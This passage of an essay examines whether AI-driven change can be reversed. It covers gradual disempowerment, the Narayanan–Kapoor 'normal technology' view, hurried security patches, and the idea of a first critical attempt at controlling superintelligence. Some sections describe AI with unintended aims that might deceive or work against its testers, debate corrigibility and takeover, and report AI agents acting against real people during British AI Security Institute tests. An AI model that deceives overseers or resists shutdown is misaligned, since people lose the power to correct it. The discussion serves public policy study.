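Suppose a port replaces 5 per cent of its original dockers with machines every year. A strike would stop 95 per cent of the cargo after the first year, half after ten years and a tenth after eighteen. Each year's change reduces the dockers' power by only five percentage points, and the port could reverse it by hiring people again. But by the time the dockers have most reason to demand this, a strike would hurt hardly anyone except themselves, so they could do little to force the port to rehire.

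Kulveit and colleagues think citizens in general could end up like these dockers, and that attempts to fix this could move the problem elsewhere. A government might tax the profits from AI and pay everybody an income. That would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The economy might be growing quickly, so the problem would not show up in the usual statistics. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

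This is a serious problem for the thesis, because every step could be small, contained and easy to undo. People could approve each step and still reach a result that none of them can reverse alone, as the residents did when they paved their front gardens one at a time. Unlike the residents, they would also lose the power to make others join them in reversing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), offers the best reason for optimism. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to change how they work. Each takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. Electric power did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In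 August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

That figure is old. A year later, the software teams in DORA's survey already used AI for about a quarter of the working day. Software may be exceptional, but it shows that some occupations can change within a few years.

Slow adoption would not solve the problem, because Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual change. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people will keep the ability to correct errors during it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make people give control away.

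Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy, like Wildavsky's, is resilience. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clear that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. But they want to rely partly on a free press and fair labour markets, which may be among the first things gradual disempowerment would weaken.

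The pessimists, too, make a questionable assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios tend to have AI advancing without interruption while people lose influence. People losing their livelihoods might well interrupt that advance by striking, voting or rioting. It is uncertain whether they would do so early enough, because the dockers have the most power in the first few years, when they have the least reason to use it.

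Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. A parliament could decide in advance to require a public review when either measure passes a set level, even if nobody has complained yet. The review might prompt people to act while they still have enough influence to do so, though it would not restore influence they had already lost.

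### Who would reverse a change

Suppose two insurance companies let AI handle claims and find that it rejects one valid claim in fifty. Either could bring back human assessors within weeks, at a cost of £30 million a year. If both did, they could raise their prices and keep their customers. But if only one did, it would also lose £100 million of business to its cheaper rival. Each may therefore keep a system that it would give up if the other did the same.

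A national regulator can solve this by giving both companies the same order, but no regulator can do that for rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect fear of falling behind to lead governments to hand over military and economic decisions to AI.

Competitors have sometimes accepted a common rule. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in a crash that automated trading probably made worse. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. Exchanges compete for business, but a halt that applies to all of them puts none at a disadvantage. The halt is also automatic, so it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to order it.

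A rule like this needs a government strong enough to impose it. AI companies that grow rich may use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, which could make them richer still. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that the US government has done little to build resilience because this requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money, in a system where too many people can block action. An emergency order from the president looks easier, even when it would do less good.

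Limiting powerful AI to a few companies can make errors easier to reverse but harder to contain. If governments allow only a few companies to build it, those companies can withdraw a bad system quickly, but they may also become too powerful for anybody to force them to. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model would affect every product that uses it. If governments let everybody have powerful AI, no company can dominate, but nobody can recall a dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access, but acknowledge that it might make superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, harder to control.

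### Corrections made in a hurry

People who are able and willing to correct an error can still do harm if they have to hurry. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations rushed to repair their systems. On 17 November, a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. The agency said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP repairs, after which some systems did "not come back up".

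Taking longer over a repair does not guarantee that it works. Microsoft had a worldwide outage partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Waiting can also be dangerous, because attackers now use AI to work out which flaw a published repair closes.

Suppose a hospital receives a repair for its records system. If it installs the repair at once, there is a 10 per cent chance that the system will be down for a day. Three days of testing would reduce this to 2 per cent. In the meantime, there is a 1 per cent chance each day of a break-in that would close the system for ten days. The expected loss, in days, is

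- 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 if the hospital installs the repair at once, and
- 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.32 if it tests the repair first.

The hospital should install the repair without testing it. If attackers were slower and the daily chance of a break-in were only 0.1 per cent, testing would reduce the expected loss to 0.05 days, so the hospital should test first. When AI speeds up attacks, careful people may therefore have good reason to skip testing, even if more of the repairs they install fail.

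Rollback is less useful here than with an ordinary update, because restoring the old version after a failed repair also restores the flaw. The hospital would do better to prepare another way of working, such as paper records for a day, so that it can keep the system off until the repair works.

### An error that nobody survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people cannot correct the most important error by learning from it. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, and training may produce aims that nobody intended. People can study and correct such a system while it is too weak to stop them. But once an AI is capable of killing everybody, the methods for controlling it have to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which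 engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach to repair once it is in space.

Testing weaker systems may not reveal how a stronger one would behave. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a cashier would steal if she alone held the keys to the vault. It trusts her with petty cash for ten years and never loses a penny. The bank still can't tell, because a thief waiting for the vault keys would also have left the petty cash alone.

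Some of those who expect recoverable failures accept that such a moment could come. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, agreed in 2022 that developers have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but he rejected the claim that they can learn little from earlier experiments and failures. For example, they can deliberately train a weak model to deceive them and see whether their tests detect it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent.

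Some researchers hope to start from an AI that is already "corrigible", meaning that it lets people change it or shut it down. Collingridge used the same word for decisions. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could begin with an AI that is corrigible in familiar conditions and carefully improve it until it is corrigible everywhere. Even this sympathetic essay concludes that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

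Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an error that kills everybody cannot be reversed, however unlikely it is. But this does not mean the first attempt must fail. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, after earlier missions had rehearsed almost every other stage of the flight. Unlike a spacecraft, though, an AI with the wrong aims might work against the people testing it.

A bank can require two people to open its vault so that the vault's safety doesn't depend on what one cashier would do alone. In the same way, developers could avoid giving any one AI enough power to make its first serious error fatal. This would be the best use of containment in the transition, but developers would have to know how much power is too much, and all of them would have to stay below that limit. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this, and want an international agreement to stop anyone from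 developing AI that powerful.

### A long reflection about fewer things

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider decisions that people cannot put off. They think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If political events also sped up tenfold, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

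MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave many problems until more advanced AI can help solve them. They cannot wait when a problem will arise before that AI is available, or when an opportunity to address it will soon close. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on sharing the benefits of AI while none of them knows who will be ahead. Once one country has a clear lead, it has less reason to sign such an agreement.

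Other decisions could be very hard to revoke. If a country gave the vote to AI systems that anybody can copy, the new voters could outnumber the old ones within days, and the old ones could no longer repeal the law by themselves. Whoever first builds industry across the solar system may also be impossible to remove.

Some philosophers have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity would make itself safe and then deliberate for as long as necessary before making irrevocable choices. Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020). The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a powerful world government could stop people from acting in the meantime, and that such a government would be dangerous.

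The design thesis suggests a narrower pause, covering only the choices that people could never reverse. If people can correct most changes, they don't need to postpone them while they deliberate, and could go on reforming schools, hospitals and companies at any speed. Governments might manage such a pause with treaties on a few subjects, such as claims in space and voting rights for AI, which would require much less power than stopping all change.

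The treaties would have to be hard to cancel, or the first government that wanted to break them would do so. MacAskill acknowledged in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent somebody from locking in something worse. A mistake in those institutions would then be hard to correct too.

A short list of protected choices also does not protect against gradual disempowerment. A parliament can postpone a vote on who owns the Moon, but dockers can lose the power to strike without any vote. If ordinary, correctable changes slowly reduced people's influence, the choices on the list might remain open while fewer and fewer people had any say in them.

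### Where only delay helps

Even if most changes can go ahead quickly, some may need to be held back, which is called selective delay. The British AI Security Institute paused only its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

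The institute could repair its barriers and try again. Delay is the only protection when people could neither stop a bad change from spreading nor recover from it afterwards. These are the clearest cases:

| Change to delay | Why people could not correct it later | What would justify going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | Anybody can keep a copy | Defences against its dangerous uses are in place |
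| Publishing a way to break common cryptography | Attackers can use it at once | Nearly all important systems use something else |
| Running an AI that its developers may be unable to stop | The first failure could be the last | Strong evidence that they can stop it, which outsiders have checked |
| Replacing most soldiers and police with AI | Nobody could force its controllers to give up their power | Courts and elected officials can take control without relying on the same AI |

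Delaying a model's release achieves little unless somebody uses the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences against cyberattack. If a government holds back a model for four months and none of them improves its defences, the delay only postpones the attacks.

People also have to recognise the dangerous changes beforehand. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose article Kapoor and Narayanan are replying to, stresses that new AI models can have abilities their developers did not expect. A government that keeps a fixed list of dangers will miss some of these. It could instead require developers to test each new model before release and delay only those that show a listed danger, although the tests would still miss abilities nobody thought to look for.

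Kapoor and Narayanan fear the opposite mistake, in which a government keeps adding to the list. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Legislators could reduce this danger by giving each delay an expiry date and saying in advance what evidence would end it sooner.

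A delay works only if it binds everyone who could make the same change. Two companies can agree not to publish a method for breaking cryptography, but their agreement protects people only until a third company finds it. The same is true of an agreement not to build an AI that its developers could not stop. If one country waits for better evidence while another goes ahead, waiting does not protect even the first country's own citizens.
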